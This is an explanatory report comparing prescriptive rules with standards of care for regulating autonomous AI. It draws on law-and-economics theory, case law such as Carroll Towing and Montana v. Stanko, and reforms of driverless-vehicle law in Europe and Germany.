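# Prescriptive rules and standards of care in the law of autonomous AI

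## What is the difference between a prescriptive rule and a standard of care?

AI systems now drive cars, read medical scans, trade securities and make payments with little or no human direction. The law governing these activities takes two basic forms, and almost every field of law mixes them. A prescriptive rule is a command whose content lawmakers fix before anyone acts, such as a speed limit or a requirement that every car have a brake pedal. A standard of care is a command such as "drive with reasonable care", whose content a judge, jury or official decides case by case, usually after someone has acted. Legislators wrote most existing rules with a human driver, doctor or trader in mind, and a duty to act like a reasonable person does not make clear what a machine has to do. Anyone drafting law for autonomous systems therefore has to ask which form adapts faster when a machine takes over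 a human job, and which adapts with less harm.

The usual account of the difference comes from the law and economics scholar Louis Kaplow. His *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) compares a ban on "driving in excess of 55 miles per hour" with a ban on "driving at an excessive speed". To apply the first, a court only has to find out how fast the car was going. To apply the second, it must also decide what speed was excessive on that road, in that weather, at that hour. A rule therefore gets its content before people act, while a standard gets it afterward. Kaplow builds on this difference in timing to argue that rules cost more to write and standards cost more to interpret and apply.

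Montana has tried a ban on excessive speed. In March 1996 the state had no numeric limit on open rural highways, only a duty to drive no faster than was "reasonable and proper" under the conditions. A patrolman followed Rudy Stanko for about eight miles as he drove a nearly new sports car at a steady 85 miles per hour, on a dry Sunday morning with hardly any traffic, and gave him a ticket. The patrolman thought 85 was too fast for a narrow road with hills and curves, but offered no opinion on what speed would have been acceptable. In *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998), the judges of the Montana Supreme Court pressed the state's Attorney General for a number, and he couldn't give one either. He answered that it would depend on the conditions and ultimately on the discretion of the officer, and the state had about 190 officers on the road. The court struck down the speed provision as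 void for vagueness, meaning that an ordinary person could not tell in advance what it prohibited and that officers were free to enforce their own idea of the limit.

The case supports only a limited conclusion about standards. The vote was 4 to 3, according to Flathead Beacon's *The Legendary Montanabahn* (2015), and the same court upheld two other infractions of Stanko's under another standard, recklessness, because he drove so fast on a two-lane highway. The majority objected to criminal punishment for speed alone, without notice of what speed was illegal. A civil claim for careless driving leaves the driver just as uncertain beforehand, but the tests the court applied concern penal statutes.

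### Detail and strictness

Kaplow treated a law's level of detail as a separate question from whether it is a rule or a standard, though people often take "rule" to mean a detailed law and "standard" to mean a brief one. Montana's speed law is an example. The provision that the court struck down listed the amount and character of traffic, the condition of the brakes, the weight of the vehicle, the grade and width of the highway, the surface, and obstructions to the view. It did not specify how much each factor counted, so a driver could study the whole list and still not know the limit. A ban on exceeding 55 is much shorter but specifies the limit exactly.

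Rules can also be intricate. Under the Montana Code Annotated's *61-8-303. Speed restrictions* (2023), the limit on interstate highways is 80 miles per hour, or 65 within larger urban areas. On other public highways it is 70 by day and 65 by night, which begins half an hour after sunset. In an urban district it is 25. A driver may exceed the limit by 10 miles per hour to overtake on a two-lane road in a marked passing zone. A driver can look up all of these details before setting out.

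Strictness is a different matter again. Lowering a limit from 80 to 60 makes the rule stricter and leaves it a rule. Nor are standards the soft option: the same Montana section also requires drivers, below the numeric caps, to go no faster than is "reasonable and prudent" given the traffic, visibility, weather and road. On a clear day that duty adds little to the limit of 80. In thick fog it might demand 30, and then the standard is by far the harsher of the two. (Lawyers use "strict liability" for something else, liability for harm whether or not the person took care.)

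### Negligence and the Hand formula

The standard of care most people will encounter is the one in negligence law. To hold a defendant liable, an injured person must sue and show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have taken, and thereby caused the harm. The legislature does not need to have listed the right precautions beforehand.

The best-known answer to what counts as reasonable is Judge Learned Hand's, in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944 men from a tug in New York Harbor adjusted the ropes of a row of barges, which broke loose soon afterwards. One barge, the *Anna C*, drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in her, and she sank with her cargo of flour. Her attendant had been away for 21 hours. Hand doubted that the attendant could have prevented the breakaway, since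 the tug's men would probably have ignored any protest. But an attendant on board would have found the leak and called for help, and two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept her afloat. The court therefore had to decide whether the owner had been careless in leaving her unattended.

Hand held that no general rule could answer this, because the risk varied with the place and the weather. The owner's duty depended on three quantities: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable for leaving out a precaution when

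B < P × L.

A precaution is due, in other words, when it costs less than the probability of the harm times its size. Hand put no figures in, but invented ones show how it works. Suppose an attendant costs $20 a day, a sinking would cost $50,000, and in a crowded harbour the chance that an unattended barge sinks on a given day is 1 in 1,000. The expected loss is $50 a day, more than the $20, so leaving the barge empty is negligent. Move the barge to a quiet creek where the chance is 1 in 10,000 and the expected loss drops to $5. Now the owner may leave her empty. The conduct and the law are the same in both places, and the legal answer is the opposite. (Strictly, the harm that counts is the part the precaution would have prevented, here the sinking and not the breakaway.)

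The court decided that it was fair to require an attendant on board during daylight working hours, unless he had an excuse for being away, and the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. Hand left open whether anyone had to be aboard at night. Other barge owners in the harbour could still use this narrow holding to decide when to keep someone on board. Standards tend to become more definite as courts decide more cases, so an old standard in a settled trade can be nearly as predictable as a rule. A new machine has no such history of decisions. Courts seldom calculate the formula's result, and the formula is better understood as an account of how judges reason about care than as a procedure they follow.

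### The forms in between

Much regulation falls between prescriptive rules, such as speed limits, and standards, such as the duty of care. These mixed forms differ in how much lawmakers decide in advance and who decides the rest.

A performance standard sets a required result and leaves the means open. For example, the American brake regulation, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard No. 135; Light vehicle brake systems*, requires a car to stop within set distances but lets its maker choose how. The same regulation has also contained a prescriptive rule that a driver must be able to work the brakes by hand or foot. Automotive Testing Technology International reports that a federal proposal would drop this requirement for vehicles built without manual controls and keep the stopping distances unchanged. Despite the word "standard" in the regulation's title, a stopping distance in metres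 is a rule on Kaplow's criterion, since the maker knows the number before building the car.

The legal scholar Cary Coglianese, in *Coglianese NAS Regulatory Design Presentation*, classifies regulations by whether they command a means or an end, and by whether they target one contributor to the danger or the whole problem. An order to install a particular warning sign commands a means for one contributor, and a limit on stopping distance commands an end for one contributor. A requirement to run a risk management system commands a means for the whole problem, and a general duty to avoid harm commands an end for the whole problem. This classification doesn't cover when a requirement's content is decided, so two requirements that both leave the means open can still be far apart on Kaplow's spectrum.

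In practice, the line between means and ends is blurry. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, quotes an American court's remark from 1988 that requiring a driver to be able to see in the dark is not very different from requiring lights. Mercatus thinks the remark shows a lack of imagination, since some later technology might do the job more cheaply. Driverless cars partly support this view. A car that measures distance with laser pulses can detect an obstacle in complete darkness, though people outside still need to see the car. When there is only one feasible way to comply, the freedom to choose the means exists in name only. The White House budget office, in a passage that appears in The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards*, calls it "misleading and inappropriate" to describe such a requirement as a performance standard.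 Some required results are also hard to test. An inspector can measure a stopping distance on a test track, but it is much harder to test whether a car notices pedestrians as well as a good driver does.

Presumptive rules give a fixed answer that evidence can overturn. Under the California Code, nobody may drive faster than is "reasonable or prudent" for the weather, visibility, traffic and road, a duty known as the basic speed law. For certain roads the state then attaches numbers to that duty. The California Vehicle Code's *Vehicle Code section 22351* makes a speed above one of these limits unlawful unless the driver proves that it was safe at that time and place. A driver caught at 32 where the limit is 25 therefore starts out in the wrong but may argue. (California also has fixed maximum speeds, and there the argument is not available.)

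The same section also makes a speed within the limit lawful unless someone clearly proves that it broke the basic speed law. This is close to a safe harbour, a provision that treats anyone who follows a stated practice as having met a broader duty. A full safe harbour would not allow that exception. It would give certainty to people who follow the stated practice, while leaving others free to use a method they think is better and risk being found in breach of the broader duty.

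Safety cases are harder to classify as rules or standards. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A legislature that requires one may specify little else. The company writes the argument, and a regulator accepts or rejects it. Once accepted, it works much like a rule that the company wrote for itself. Its content is settled before the system is put to use, as with a rule, but after the legislature has passed the law, as with a standard.

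Principles-based regulation is closest to the standard of care. Much of British financial law consists of broad duties, such as the duty to conduct business with due skill and care, which a regulator interprets and enforces. Unlike negligence law, this approach lets the regulator publish guidance in advance and act against a firm before anybody has lost money.

### One journey, several layers of law

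An ordinary car journey falls under many of these forms at once, because different bodies of law govern the car, the driving, the driver and the aftermath of a crash.

| Layer | Requirement | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Product approval | The car stops within a set distance | Performance standard |
| Product approval | A driver can work the brakes by hand or foot | Prescriptive rule |
| Conduct | A fixed maximum speed | Prescriptive rule |
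| Conduct | A Californian limit that evidence can rebut | Presumptive rule |
| Conduct | A speed that suits the weather and traffic | Standard of care |
| Licence | A minimum age and a driving test | Prescriptive rule |
| Liability | Compensation for harm from careless driving | Standard of care |

A licensed driver in California is going home in heavy rain at 60 mph, where the maximum is 65, and hits the car in front. The car's maker has declared that the brakes meet the federal standard (self-certification); in Europe, an authority would have approved the design before sale (type approval). Even if the car and driver met all these requirements, a police officer may still decide that 60 was too fast for the rain, and a jury may decide that a careful driver would have left a longer gap.

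A requirement for manual brake controls becomes an obstacle to selling a driverless car that has none, however well it stops, and the licensing rules have no driver to apply to. Open duties also become harder to apply. California's basic speed law begins "No person shall drive", so someone has to decide who that person is when software chooses the speed. Negligence law raises a similar question about whether to judge the care of the software developer, the fleet operator or the owner. Calling a whole country's traffic law "standards-based" obscures these problems. It is fairer to compare single requirements, such as one country's requirement for manual brakes with another's.

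### What counts as faster and safer

This report uses two measures of how fast law adapts. The first is the time from when a machine becomes workable to when its routine use is lawful. A machine is workable when it does the whole job, within stated limits, without a person standing by to intervene. Use is routine when an operator who meets the ordinary conditions can offer the service to the public without special permission from the regulator. An exemption, which is official permission to depart from a rule, usually for a limited time or number of vehicles, is only a partial step towards lawful routine use.

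The other measure is the number of legal changes needed on the way: new statutes, amended regulations, exemptions and official reinterpretations. Either measure alone can mislead. Engineering trouble or lack of money also causes delay, and a country that has changed no laws may have a flexible standard that already covers the machine, or may not yet have had an accident that brought the question before a court.

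Safety means harm per unit of use, compared with a human baseline. If a fleet of driverless cars has 3 injury crashes in 2 million miles, its rate is 1.5 per million. If human drivers on the same roads have 3 per million, the fleet's rate is half theirs. It matters that the roads are the same, because a fleet that works only in dry, well-mapped suburbs ought to have a lower rate than a national average that includes icy mountain roads. Deaths are harder to compare than injuries. The US has a little over one traffic death per hundred million miles, so a fleet that has driven only a few million miles will probably have had no deaths even if it is no safer than human drivers. In medicine the unit might be a patient or a scan, and in payments a transaction. The measure fits trading worst, because a faulty program can do most of its damage to people who never dealt with it.

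The rate of machine harm also omits the harm that continues before a safer machine is permitted. A state that bans driverless cars records no driverless crashes, but its human drivers keep crashing as before. So we can learn little about a law from a low rate unless we also know how much use the law allowed.

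## In theory, which of the two copes better with fast change?

Lawmakers face continuous calls to make the law future-proof, as Dickinson observes in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026). The usual advice is to write a standard rather than a rule, because a duty to take reasonable care can still apply to driverless cars without amendment, while a rule about brake pedals would have to be rewritten. Economists and lawyers who have studied the choice closely are less sure that standards cope better. Much depends on how often people engage in the regulated activity and on whether courts keep up with change better than rulemakers do.

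### Kaplow's cost argument

Kaplow considers the work a law requires of the lawmakers who write it, the people who decide what to do under it, and the court or official who applies it. A rule takes more work to write than a standard, largely because of the research involved. To set a speed limit, someone has to study the road and its accidents and choose a number that works for rain, darkness and heavy lorries. A legislature can quickly write a standard such as "drive at a reasonable speed" and leave the research to the courts.

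People who want to obey the law also have to work out what it requires. In *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, the law professor Korobkin (2000) gives the example of a manufacturer who wants to dump a by-product in a landfill near houses. Under a rule, he can look up what the law allows. Under a standard that permits disposal where it is reasonable, he probably has to study the health risks, the neighbourhood and the cost of the alternatives before he can guess what a court would decide. Some manufacturers will not do that work. Kaplow therefore expects conduct to follow a rule more closely than a standard, even where a court applying the standard would eventually reach a better answer.

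Lawmakers pay to draft a rule once, while the extra cost of a standard recurs with every decision, so rules are better suited to frequent conduct. If a rule costs an extra $10 million to draft and makes each decision $50 cheaper, it recovers the extra cost after 200,000 decisions. Kaplow contrasts chemicals such as automotive and dry-cleaning fluids, which countless businesses dispose of in much the same way, with chemicals that few people use, and in varied settings. A detailed rule makes sense for motor oil, but one for a rare solvent may never save enough to cover the cost of drafting it.

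The economist Shavell (2012) gives a reason to think that standards are cheaper to apply than this suggests. Inspectors ordinarily check compliance with a regulation whether or not anything has gone wrong, while a court examines someone's care under negligence law only if harm occurs. The court therefore looks at few cases and can examine each in more detail. This weakens Kaplow's argument about courts, but people still have to work out what a standard requires before they act, whether or not an accident follows.

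### Keeping the law up to date

The discussion so far has assumed that the right answer stays the same over time. Korobkin calls change in the right answer over time "chronological heterogeneity". For example, a safety device may be too expensive to be worth installing this year but cheap enough next year. A rule that excuses manufacturers from installing it is right this year but wrong next year, and changing it costs money. A standard that requires every cost-justified precaution is right in both years without amendment.

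Kaplow reports the common belief that standards cope better with change, and replies that how easily a rule can be changed is itself a design choice. A legislature that expects to revise a rule often can delegate the job to an agency. It is therefore fairer to compare a standard with a rule that someone is responsible for revising, because comparing it with a rule that is never revised makes the standard look better than it is.

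Delegation doesn't guarantee speed, though. An American federal agency ordinarily has to publish a proposal, take comments and respond to them before a rule takes effect, and then opponents can sue. Whether Kaplow's reply works in a given field depends on how long it takes to revise a rule there.

### A worked illustration

The following illustration is this report's own, and its figures are invented. Suppose that a rule fits the technology perfectly on the day it takes effect and then fits a little worse each year, while courts applying a standard always use current knowledge. The net gain per decision from using the rule instead of the standard is

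d − gT/2 − F/(nT).

Here d is the saving in applying the rule, g is the yearly growth in the cost of misfit, T is the number of years between revisions, F is the extra drafting cost of each revision, and n is the number of decisions a year. The cost of misfit rises from zero just after a revision to gT just before the next, so it averages gT/2. The extra drafting cost of each revision is spread over the nT decisions made before the next one.

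Frequent revision reduces misfit but raises drafting costs. The best interval between revisions is T = √(2F/(gn)), which gives a net gain of d − √(2gF/n). For example, d might be $50, g $40 and F $10 million.

| Decisions a year | Time between revisions | Net gain per decision from the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.2 years (the best available) | −$39 |
| 10 million | 12 weeks (the best available) | +$41 |
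| 10 million | 2.5 years | about $0 |
| 10 million | 5 years | −$50 |

With 100,000 decisions a year, the standard does better no matter how the agency times its revisions of the rule. The rule needs at least 320,000 decisions a year to break even. With 10 million, it does much better than the standard if the agency revises it at least every two and a half years or so. If the agency takes five years, the rule loses that whole advantage, almost entirely because of misfit, which costs $100 a decision, compared with 20 cents for drafting.

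If the technology moves four times as fast, g is $160. With 10 million decisions a year, a rule that the agency revises every six weeks still beats the standard by about $32, but the longest revision interval at which the rule breaks even falls from two and a half years to about seven months. So for frequent conduct, faster change is a reason to prefer a standard only if the rulemaker is slow.

The result is sensitive to d, so Shavell's point about enforcement costs matters here. If a rule saves $5 a decision instead of $50, it needs 32 million decisions a year to break even, a hundred times as many as before. The formula also leaves out the cost to everyone of learning a new version of the law every 12 weeks, which could be large for small firms but trivial for a company that can load the change into its software.

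### If the courts are slow as well

The illustration's least realistic assumption is that courts apply a standard without delay. The *Anna C*, the barge in Hand's negligence case, sank in January 1944, and the court ruled in 1947. Barges changed little in those three years. A company that sells autonomous software may replace its product many times between an accident and an appeal, so that the judgment concerns a version nobody runs any more.

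This delay does little injustice to the defendant, since a court can ask what was reasonable at the time of the accident. It harms everyone else, because they have to act in the meantime on old decisions or on none. If people follow the latest precedent and it is on average L years out of date, the standard also has a misfit, gL, and the rule's net gain rises by that amount. With g back at $40, a lag of one year is enough to make the rule the better choice at 100,000 decisions a year. With a lag of 15 months, even the rule that the agency revises every five years is better than the standard.

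Precedent can also make a standard become outdated, just as a rule can. Korobkin imagines a law that requires landlords to provide "habitable" apartments. A court holds that an apartment without heat is not habitable, and later courts follow that decision without reconsidering the question, so on that point the standard has become a rule. This is convenient while the answer stays the same, but when the answer changes, no agency is responsible for revising the rule, and the courts must wait for someone to bring a suitable case.

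Many suitable cases settle before judgment. A settlement creates no precedent, and if its terms are confidential, other firms learn nothing from it. Large defendants can also settle the claims they expect to lose and fight those they expect to win, so the reported decisions may make the law look more lenient than it is. Korobkin expects standards to produce more litigation than rules do, partly because self-serving bias leads each side to read an ambiguous duty in its own favour and overestimate its chances in court. He rightly counts this litigation as a cost, but it also produces new precedents.

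Hindsight causes a different kind of error. Korobkin cites experiments in which people who knew that an event had happened gave higher estimates of its probability than people who did not. In the previous section's quiet creek example, the owner could reasonably leave the barge unattended because an attendant cost $20 a day and the expected loss was only $5. A jury that has heard about the wreck may put the chance of a sinking ten times too high. It would then calculate an expected loss of $50 and find the owner negligent. Under a rule requiring an attendant, the jury would only have to decide whether one was there.

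According to Korobkin, even trained adjudicators find hindsight bias hard to overcome. He suggests that courts could sometimes keep jurors from learning the outcome until they have decided what was reasonable, or could judge conduct by the customs of the trade, which hindsight distorts less. The second remedy isn't much use for a new machine, because there may be no trade custom yet.

People who foresee such errors may take too much care. Korobkin reasons that drivers who dislike risk and cannot tell how fast they may legally drive will waste time by driving much more slowly than the law requires. The waste could be more serious with autonomous machines, because a cautious company may keep a machine off the market even though it would do less harm than the people it replaces. Schwartzstein and Shleifer model a world in which regulators and courts both make mistakes about which firms should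 take precautions. They find that letting regulation pre-empt lawsuits may be efficient where the activity's social returns exceed the expected harm from too little precaution. This result depends on how competent the regulators and courts are, so it does not justify replacing liability with regulatory approval in every case.

Over-caution may not be the main problem. Self-serving bias pushes people toward too little caution, since most drivers think their own speed is reasonable. Uncertainty can also help a weak enforcer. When a state fails to enforce a clear rule, firms can see that it lacks the means and may break the rule to some extent with impunity. Almendares and Gilbert (2021), in *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards*, show that firms learn less about the state's capacity when a standard goes unenforced, because they cannot be sure whether the state was unable to act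 or was satisfied with what they did. Some will then comply even though the state could not have forced them to. A regulator short of engineers may benefit from this for a while.

Korobkin also finds faults in rules. If the law bans noise above 100 decibels at night, a selfish neighbour plays his stereo at 99 beside an open window, and a considerate one may come to think that 99 is socially acceptable. A rule that requires a particular safety device binds even a manufacturer whose design makes the device redundant. A company that has to fit a brake pedal in a driverless car is in much the same position. After adding up effects that often conflict, Korobkin concludes that lawmakers have no formula for choosing between rules and standards. He thinks they can only weigh the factors case by case, so the choice itself calls for a standard.

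### When the defendant cannot pay

A standard that works through lawsuits is also weak where the people harmed are unlikely to sue. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, compares liability with safety regulation on four grounds. Liability does well where private parties know more about the risk than the authorities do. Regulation does better where those who cause harm could not pay for all of it, or would probably escape a suit. The fourth ground is administrative cost. A firm with a new machine usually knows much more about it than a regulator does, which favours liability. But a faulty program may spread small losses over thousands of strangers, none of whom has enough at stake to sue, which favours regulation.

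*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) examines people and companies that can't pay in full for the harm they cause. Someone with assets of $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because he can't lose more than he has. In one of Shavell's examples, a utility with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, and then spend too little on its safety. A small company that releases a widely used AI agent could be in a similar position.

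A firm's inability to pay full damages weakens negligence less than it weakens strict liability. Suppose, with invented figures, that a precaution costs $400 and cuts the chance of a $100,000 accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. It prevents an expected loss of $1,000, so a firm ought to take it. Under strict liability, a firm with only $30,000 would save 1 percent of $30,000, or $300, so it skips the precaution. Under negligence, the firm escapes liability altogether by taking care. It would save 2 percent of $30,000, or $600, so it takes the precaution. If it has only $15,000, the saving drops to $300 and it skips the precaution under negligence too.

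This advantage depends on the firm knowing what counts as due care. Shavell's model assumes that it does, but a firm with a new kind of machine seldom knows. If the $30,000 firm believes there is more than a two-thirds chance that a court would find the $400 precaution inadequate anyway, the expected saving falls below $400 and the firm again skips the precaution. Fast change therefore weakens the incentive to take care even when the firm has a fair amount to lose.

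Insurance helps only partly. The person with $30,000 who buys cover for $100,000 spends seven-tenths of the premium on losses he would never have had to bear, so he may sensibly decline. If he does buy, the effect on care depends on what the insurer can observe. An insurer that can cheaply check for a safety device will charge less to those who have one. If it cannot tell how well a firm trains its operators, the policy reduces the firm's incentive to train them. Shavell (2005) examines laws that require minimum assets or liability insurance. Such a requirement is a prescriptive rule meant to make the standard of care effective.

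In Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), neither regulation nor liability alone reduces risk by the right amount. The regulator knows too little about the risk, and firms don't take full account of liability because they may never be sued or may be unable to pay. Either can be the better of the two, but using both is generally better than using one. This favours a modest regulatory minimum with negligence liability on top. A minimum that lags behind the technology then does less damage, as long as it doesn't forbid a better approach.

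### What a regulator can learn by waiting

Standards get their specific content later than rules do, and most of this literature treats that delay as a disadvantage. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, find that it also has a benefit, because a regulator that waits can infer from firms' behavior what compliance costs them, information that only the firms have at the outset.

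In their numerical example, with the figures put into dollars, a precaution is worth $50 to the public for each firm that takes it. It costs some firms $10 and others $100, and the regulator has to set one requirement for all of them. The regulator does not know what share of the firms have low costs, and every share from none to all is equally likely. If it chooses a rule, it has to decide at once. Its best guess is that half the firms have low costs, which makes the average cost of compliance $55. That is more than the $50 benefit, so the regulator requires nothing and the public gains nothing.

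If the regulator chooses a standard, it announces only that firms must take due care. Low-cost firms take the precaution because each assumes that many others are like itself and that the final requirement will be strict. High-cost firms assume the opposite and don't take it. The regulator then counts the firms that took the precaution and imposes it on everyone if they exceed 55 percent. Firms that guessed wrong pay $5 to change course. Even after those payments, the standard yields an average gain of $7.60 per firm, compared with zero for the rule. The gain falls to $4.60 when the regulator is more confident from the start that the share of low-cost firms is near half. The less a regulator knows about compliance costs, the more it gains from waiting, and it may know very little about those costs when a machine is new.

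Standards lose their advantage if changing course is expensive. In the version with many small firms, the best rule does at least as well as any standard once the cost of adjustment exceeds the low-cost firms' cost of compliance, which is $10 in this example. This could matter a lot for autonomous machines, because a company can often correct software with an update, but adding a sensor to every vehicle in a fleet is much more expensive.

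The number of firms also matters. When there are many small firms, none can influence the final requirement. A single large firm can deliberately hold back on compliance, knowing that the regulator won't order a retrofit if it would cost more than it is worth. Kotowski and colleagues find that a rule is better for a single firm if adjustment is costly and the firm probably has low compliance costs, because the regulator commits itself before the firm can try to influence the requirement. At intermediate adjustment costs, the standard can be the better choice even with one firm. A regulator that faces a handful of large AI developers is closer to the single-firm case than to the case with many small firms.

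Their standard is quite different from negligence. A regulator decides what it requires for the whole industry at once, and the model leaves out mistakes by courts. The model also assumes that rules and standards take effect over comparable periods, so it can be used to study the value of information but not which form is faster. Kotowski and colleagues suggest a hybrid in which a rule first excludes the lowest level of care and a standard later settles how much more is due. This somewhat resembles proposals for regulating AI in stages.

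### Replacing both with precise commands

Lawyers have also asked whether technology could make the choice unnecessary. In *The Death of Rules and Standards*, Casey and Niblett (2015) predict a new form of law that they call the micro-directive. Lawmakers would state a goal, machines would translate it into simple commands covering every possible situation, and each person would receive the command that fits their case. On Montana's open highway, Rudy Stanko would have seen a speed limit on his dashboard, calculated for his car, that road and that Sunday morning, and it would have changed when the rain began. Casey and Niblett expect micro-directives to have the benefits of both rules and standards without the drawbacks of either. Motorway speed limits that vary with traffic and weather are a crude version.

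They expect the drafting cost, F in the illustration above, to fall towards zero. If it did, the best interval between revisions would also shrink towards zero, misfit would disappear and the rule would keep its whole saving, d. Rules would then be better than standards in nearly every case.

But computing power makes standards cheaper as well. Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* makes the opposite prediction. The chief drawback of standards and judge-made law is that people find it hard to predict how courts will apply them. Better legal search and prediction reduce that uncertainty, while the law can still develop as courts meet new facts. In the illustration, d therefore falls too. If F and d both drop to a tenth of their former values, the number of decisions a rule needs to break even rises from 320,000 a year to 3.2 million. Drafting would have to become a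 hundred times cheaper to offset a tenfold fall in d. The figures are invented, but they show that cheaper drafting alone does not settle the matter in favour of Casey and Niblett.

Prediction is also weakest when change is fast. A program that learns from past accidents or judgments has little to learn from when a machine is new, and after each major update some of what it has learned is out of date. It would lag behind as precedent does, though perhaps by less. A large firm that knew which data the program relied on could also adjust its conduct to get a lenient command, much as the single firm does in the model by Kotowski and colleagues.

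Prediction also cannot supply the goal. A program might estimate the probability of harm in Hand's formula better than any judge, but someone still has to decide how to weigh an injury against a delay or a company's expense. Montana's legislature listed the factors that bore on a proper speed and left patrolmen and courts to weigh them. For micro-directives, it would have to assign numerical weights before the system could issue any command, which would involve much of the difficulty of writing a rule. It would also have to decide what happens when a command is wrong. If obedience is a complete defence, an injured person has no claim against the driver, and the court never hears the case that might have exposed the error.

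## How did prescriptive vehicle law make room for cars without drivers?

In theory, a prescriptive rule can keep working well as circumstances change if someone revises it often enough. Vehicle law is a good test of this because so much of it consisted of detailed commands about drivers and the controls they use. Between 2016 and 2026, lawmakers in Geneva, Berlin, Washington and Beijing changed those commands to allow automated vehicles, by different methods and at very different speeds.

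Engineers grade driving automation in levels. At the lower levels, known as driver assistance, the car may steer and brake, but a person must watch the road throughout and remains responsible. A Level 3 car drives itself under set conditions, but a person must be ready to take over when the car signals. A Level 4 car needs nobody to take over as long as it stays within its limits, such as a mapped district or a maximum speed. Level 3 and Level 4 cars both have an automated driving system (ADS).

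### The treaty that required a driver

The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic (1968), to which most European countries belong, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver and requires that driver to be able to control the vehicle at all times. An amendment that took effect in March 2016 relaxed only the second requirement. Systems that influence how a vehicle is driven now satisfied it if they met the UN's technical regulations, or if the driver could override them or switch them off. This allowed a car to steer itself along a motorway, but the car still needed a driver.

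Eight countries, including France, Sweden and Russia, proposed the next step in the *Revised Amendment proposal to the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic* (2020). The proposal was made at the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts negotiations on both traffic rules and vehicle design. Its new Article 34bis treats the driver requirement as met while a vehicle is using an automated driving system (ADS) that complies with the technical rules and operating legislation of the country where it is driving. The article applies only within that country, so allowing driverless cars in one country does not oblige others to accept them.

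Article 34bis replaces a fixed command with a reference to national law, which each country can revise without amending the treaty. This makes it easier to update a rule that is otherwise very hard to amend. But the article contains no safety requirement of its own, so the difficult drafting is left to national lawmakers.

The amendment took a little under two years, most of it spent in waiting periods. The negotiators adopted the text in September 2020, and the UN circulated it in January 2021. According to the Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Proposal of Amendment to Article 1*, a British government paper, countries then had twelve months to object, and the amendment would pass unless a third of them did. After a further required wait of six months, it took effect on 14 July 2022.

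The old wording may not have prevented much. The British government thought the 1968 convention was already flexible enough for automated vehicles, and described the amendment as a restatement of what it was already doing. The Geneva Convention of 1949 also requires a driver, and its members have felt no pressure to change it. In the United States, which belongs to the 1949 convention but never joined the 1968 one, robotaxis have carried paying passengers for years even though the treaty still requires a driver. A rule that looks absolute can therefore leave room for interpretation, in this case over who or what counts as the driver. Article 34bis was more useful to governments that read the text more strictly or wanted certainty before companies invested.

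### Germany's law arrived before its cars

Germany was among the countries that read the treaty more strictly, but it didn't wait for it to change. An act of 2017 let drivers hand over control to a Level 3 system and turn their attention from the road, provided they stayed ready to take over. A second act, in force from July 2021, allowed Level 4 vehicles with no driver, a year before Article 34bis took effect. An ordinance setting out the technical and procedural detail followed in July 2022. The Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *German Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024) dates the start of work on the concept to September 2019, so the process took just under three years.

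The drafters invented a role called technical supervision to satisfy the convention as it then stood. The vehicle must be able to reach a person who can approve a manoeuvre and switch the system off. This person isn't the driver and doesn't have to watch the vehicle constantly. For example, if a car can only pass an obstacle by crossing a solid line, it sends the control centre a request for permission.

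A company that wants to run a vehicle under the act has to pass three stages:

1. The Federal Motor Transport Authority, known by its German initials KBA, grants an operating permit for the vehicle, after checking it against general requirements and others specific to where it will run.
2. The authority of the federal state concerned approves the operating area.
3. The local registration office registers the vehicle, once it has seen both approvals and proof of insurance.

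A commercial taxi service also needs a licence under passenger transport law (Kizilirmak 2026, *Robotaxis in Deutschland*). The ministry wanted to end the states' earlier practice of granting individual exceptions, and Germany did very well on the first measure of speed used here. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, opened driverless rides to the public in Arizona in 2020. Less than two years later, German law provided a route to routine use without an exemption.

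Hardly anyone has used Germany's rules for driverless service. By June 2024 the KBA had approved 91 systems for trials, about ten of them at Level 4, but the ministry listed no operating permits for regular driverless service. *Are things finally on the move?* (March 2026), by TÜV NORD, a firm that tests such vehicles for approval, reported that Germany's automated shuttles still ran on test permits. Volkswagen's electric minibuses in Hamburg had safety drivers, and the company expected approval to remove them by 2027.

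There is no sign that any passenger service on German streets had permission to run without a safety driver by early December 2026. A twelve-metre electric bus was due to start carrying passengers through ordinary Munich traffic on 17 November, but idowa's *Fahren ohne Fahrer* ("driving without a driver", 2026) explains that safety staff ride along to take over in an emergency. Another shuttle had by then received a trial permit for public roads, according to idw's *Erprobungsgenehmigung für automatisiertes Shuttle auf öffentlicher Straße* (2026). The KBA approved a driverless system from Bosch and Mercedes-Benz in November 2022, but it only parks cars in a single garage at Stuttgart airport.

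Kizilirmak regards the delay as the understandable result of a system that deliberately puts proof of safety before growth. That is probably part of it, but the second stage of approval has also been slow to take shape because the rules lack detail. The legislature didn't specify which tests show that a vehicle can cope with a given area, the state authorities had never had to decide this, and committees were still drafting the test requirements in 2026. Under negligence law, a company facing an open-ended duty can go ahead and risk being found liable, but a company that needs approval first has to wait until an official is satisfied. An open-ended requirement can therefore cause a longer delay than a detailed one if nobody has settled what should satisfy the official.

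Commercial choices also matter. Waymo only announced in September 2026 that it would begin test drives in Munich, with a public service planned for late 2027. The company hasn't yet applied, so the law can't be blamed for keeping it out.

### From a numerical test to a safety case

The second body of law governs how vehicles are built. Countries that belong to a 1958 UN agreement recognise each other's type approvals, which are based on shared regulations for parts such as brakes, lamps and mirrors. Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, was the first of these regulations for a car that drives itself. It covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function, on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing traffic. At first it capped the speed at 60 kilometres per hour, which in practice limited its use to traffic jams. An amendment raised the cap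 to 130 and permitted automatic lane changes from January 2023.

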